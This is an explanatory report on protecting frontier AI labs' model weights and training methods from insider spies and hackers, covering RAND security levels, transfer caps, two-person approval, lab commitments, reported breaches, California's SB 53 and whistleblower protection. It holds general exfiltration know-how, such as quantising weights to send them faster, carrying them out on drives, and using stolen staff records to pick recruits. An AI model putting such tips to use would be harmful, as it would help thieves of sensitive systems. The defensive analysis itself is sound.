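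A thief can halve the time needed to send the weights over a network connection by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8, which usually reduces the model's quality only a little. Carrying the weights out on a drive avoids the connection altogether, so the lab also has to control who can plug in a drive and what leaves the building.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical. The answer depends partly on what the model is for. Text takes up roughly 4 bytes per token (the word fragments that models produce), so a 100-megabit-per-second link could carry about three million tokens a second, enough for tens of thousands of simultaneous conversations. That is plenty for a model that only the lab's researchers use, but far too little for a public service with hundreds of millions of users or for one that produces video.

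The most detailed plan for level 5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit group that includes security staff from the labs. It proposes keeping weights in "Weight Enclaves", sealed networks that each occupy a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Only code that has passed testing can run inside, so a researcher could not open a terminal and experiment on the model.

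The draft concedes that this might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites, because they have to exchange so much data. It aims to give labs the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, has since proposed a national effort to reach that level.

### Two-person approval and fewer people with access

A cap does little if one person can raise it or sign out a drive, so Level 3 requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. How much this helps depends on how many people can approve them.

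The table gives the chance that the people with access to a lab's model weights include enough spies to steal the weights, assuming that one employee in 1,000 is a spy and that spies are spread at random among staff.

| People with access to weights | One person can act alone | Two people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

If 20 people have access to the weights, requiring a second person's approval makes theft by an insider about a hundred times less likely. If 1,000 people have access, more than a third of the risk remains, because a spy could probably find an accomplice among them. The lab can make collusion harder by choosing the second person at random.

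These figures overstate how well the rule works, because they are based on the assumption that an honest second person always notices. Ding's intern swiped his badge for him as a favour, without knowing what Ding was doing. An engineer who receives twenty approval requests a day from a trusted colleague will probably stop reading them. Two-person approval works best for actions that are rare and easy to understand, such as copying a complete set of weights.

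Some of RAND's experts insisted that a lab could not secure its weights without cutting the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. As a compromise, RAND suggests giving researchers software that lets them use and study a model but not copy it. This should satisfy most researchers, because they want to know what a model does and have no reason to download it. But a lab would still have to trust the people who maintain the software with more access than the researchers have.

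### Why training methods are harder to protect

These limits do little to protect training methods. A data transfer cap low enough to delay theft of the weights by three months still lets a design document out in eight seconds, and an employee who remembers what the document says doesn't need to transfer it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's scale to such methods. It estimates that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of methods could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power. The experts consulted for the paper thought it feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs, to get methods through people, including employees who talk too much.

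The main proposed remedy is compartmentation, which gets stricter at each level. The lower levels are mostly ordinary good practice. At levels 4 and 5, the lab would put teams in separate shielded facilities and restrict researchers' travel and communication. A lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods, because protecting methods interferes with far more of the working day.

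The stricter measures slow research, so they are worthwhile only if they reduce the risk of theft enough to make up for the delay. As a rough calculation, suppose they slow a lab's research by 20%, so that it loses about 2.4 months of progress a year. If a complete theft would make the lab lose a 12-month lead, the measures are worthwhile only if they reduce the annual chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points. With a 5% slowdown, five points would be enough. This calculation leaves out any danger to the public from stolen methods, which would justify more secrecy. It also leaves out researchers who resign because they dislike working under the measures, and take the methods with them.

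### What the labs have promised

Anthropic introduced its current baseline of protections, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025. In its report on them, Anthropic listed limits on outgoing data and "two-party authorization systems", and said the aim was to protect weights from non-state attackers.

About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders that these protections had to guard against under its ASL-3 standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all insiders working for a state and to "sophisticated insiders" working for anyone else, a group it defined as people who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore did not require protection against the employees who could most easily steal the weights, though admitting this was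 better than making a promise the company could not keep.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the industry, the policy recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 once AI can automate AI research. It also recommends controls that would prevent even the staff with the most access, up to the chief executive, from causing a catastrophe.

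Anthropic will not commit to those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause to add protections while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This argument is good for pausing development but weaker for security, because a lab that protects its weights better than its rivals do gets much of the benefit itself, even though its research slows.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) says it aims to have central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and by other AI models. By 1 July 2027, it aims to have made most of the improvements needed to address a long list of security weaknesses. The roadmap states that Anthropic's models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The models might therefore become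 much more worth stealing several months before the company finishes those security improvements.

Anthropic's record on isolated networks is mixed. Its *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in May the company postponed a study of them by four and a half months and doubted that they were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had put less effort into the guards and locks those environments would need.

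OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required models with dangerous capabilities to have security controls that met the company's own "High" standard. For models in the most dangerous category, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified stronger controls. These standards don't correspond to RAND's levels, so it is hard to tell whether they should stop a recruited employee. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" and shared unreleased weights only with Microsoft, whose staff would then have been insiders too.

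Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. It recommended level 2 for models that could substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons, level 3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. RAND's level 2 does not cover insiders. Google DeepMind warned that it might not adopt the measures unless other developers did the same.

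### More counterintelligence staff and more walls

The labs are spending more on the problem. Ma reports that Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data, counted nine counterintelligence hires at Anthropic in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI made nine such hires in 2025 and 22 in 2026 up to the same date. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

Labs are also changing their offices. According to Constantin, OpenAI has turnstiles, "tented spaces" that close off parts of its offices, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. Meta goes further, with a restricted building for its Superintelligence Lab. These barriers don't protect against staff who are allowed inside, but they should reduce what employees overhear by accident. That makes them one of the few measures that protect methods as well as weights.

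These figures measure how much effort labs put into security, but not how well it works. A lab may hire counterintelligence staff because it has found spies, fears them, or has twice as many employees to look after. Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. If OpenAI's security measures were already in place in September, they failed to keep a recorder out of a room its executives used.

Staged thefts would provide better evidence. RAND's level 4 includes repeated attempts by testers to get weights out. A lab could publish how many attempts succeeded and how long its staff took to notice, without explaining how the testers did it. A bad result might embarrass the lab, but customers and governments would learn far more from a few years of these figures than from the number of former CIA officers it employs.

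*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let an unauthorised group use Mythos Preview, a model the company had released to only a few customers. Using a model is much less serious than having its weights, because the company can cut off the users. But the case suggests that a lab has to trust more people than its own employees.

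### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum, 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

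That belief may have been right, but it was a poor reason not to call the FBI. A company sees only what happened on its own systems, while the FBI may know the same hacker from other cases. A private hacker can also later sell what he stole to a state. OpenAI acted differently in 2026, when it took the recorder case to the FBI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent board members a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human resources had warned him over the memo. He said the company's stated reason for firing him was that he had shared a document about safety and security with three outside researchers. According to him, he had removed anything sensitive from the document, and such sharing was normal. He also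 said the company told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI replied that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, including the 2023 intrusion, which it said it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. Outsiders can't settle these disputes without seeing the document and the company's records. Both sides agree that he raised security concerns. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, colleagues who knew only that he had raised concerns and been dismissed might have decided to keep their own concerns to themselves.

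### What staff records offer a recruiter

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to the trade site eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards for such research.

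If Cathedral's account is right, the salary records and messages could greatly help a spy decide whom to recruit. Burkett's second step of recruitment is to assess a person's access and motives, which normally takes months of conversation. Salary records would show who earns much less than colleagues in the same job. Messages would show who works on what, who has just lost an argument about promotion, and whose parent is ill. A recruiter could use both to pick the few most promising people out of thousands before speaking to any of them.

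China-based hackers have stolen far more revealing files from the US government. RAND cites the breach of the Office of Personnel Management, which affected tens of millions of security-clearance records. Those records are based on a form, the SF-86, that asks about relatives, debts and foreign contacts.

Thiergart and colleagues want labs to collect a private version of the same form from every employee. The forms would help a lab notice conflicts of interest, but a thief who got them could use them to work out whom to recruit from the entire staff and how. A lab that collects them should protect them as carefully as its unreleased research and keep them out of its ordinary personnel software. It could also delete the answers once it has made a decision, but then it couldn't compare them with the answers from the next round of vetting.

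### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of protection, and developers may redact details for security reasons.

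Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A theft by a spy who copied a model and took it abroad might therefore never be reported. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends broadening the definition to include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. That would be a clear improvement, because the government needs to know about a theft before anyone gets hurt.

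AI companies' promises to the federal government are voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would invest in safeguards against insider threats to unreleased weights. In September 2026 companies signed a new accord with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards will determine whether the auditors look for spies or only for dangerous models.

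### Monitoring and whistleblowers

Whistleblowers and spies can be hard to tell apart with monitoring software, because both may read other teams' reports, save copies and contact people against the company's wishes. A system like the one Anthropic plans, which searches records of all critical work for worrying behaviour, could flag an employee gathering evidence that the lab has hidden a failed safety test. Even if the software never flags anyone unfairly, employees who know about it may be too afraid to collect such evidence.

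Compartmentation keeps a spy from piecing information together, but it also makes it harder for honest employees to discover wrongdoing. If one team knows only that a model failed a test and another knows only that the company told customers it had passed, neither can see the problem.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to managers who can investigate. The largest developers must also let these staff report anonymously within the company. Because a developer must follow its published framework, these staff could report it for neglecting the weight protections described there. The law would not cover most other employees, or anyone who took the evidence to a journalist or an outside researcher.

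Federal trade-secret law also makes an exception for people who disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of law. This could protect an employee who reports fraud, but perhaps not one who reports a danger that no law forbids.

Labs have sometimes gone too far in demanding silence. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after they became public. Such terms mostly deter people who want to criticise the company openly, and do little to stop a spy, who is already breaking more serious rules.

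A lab can narrow its monitoring of staff and still keep it useful. It has good reason to log every access to its weights and every large transfer, and few whistleblowers need to copy the weights to support their claims. It has much less reason to read employees' messages to a lawyer, a regulator or the internal reporting line. The lab could exclude those channels from monitoring and let an outside ombudsman, with clearance to see the relevant documents, investigate reports. A spy could misuse such a channel to pass on a training method, but could also do so in person outside work.
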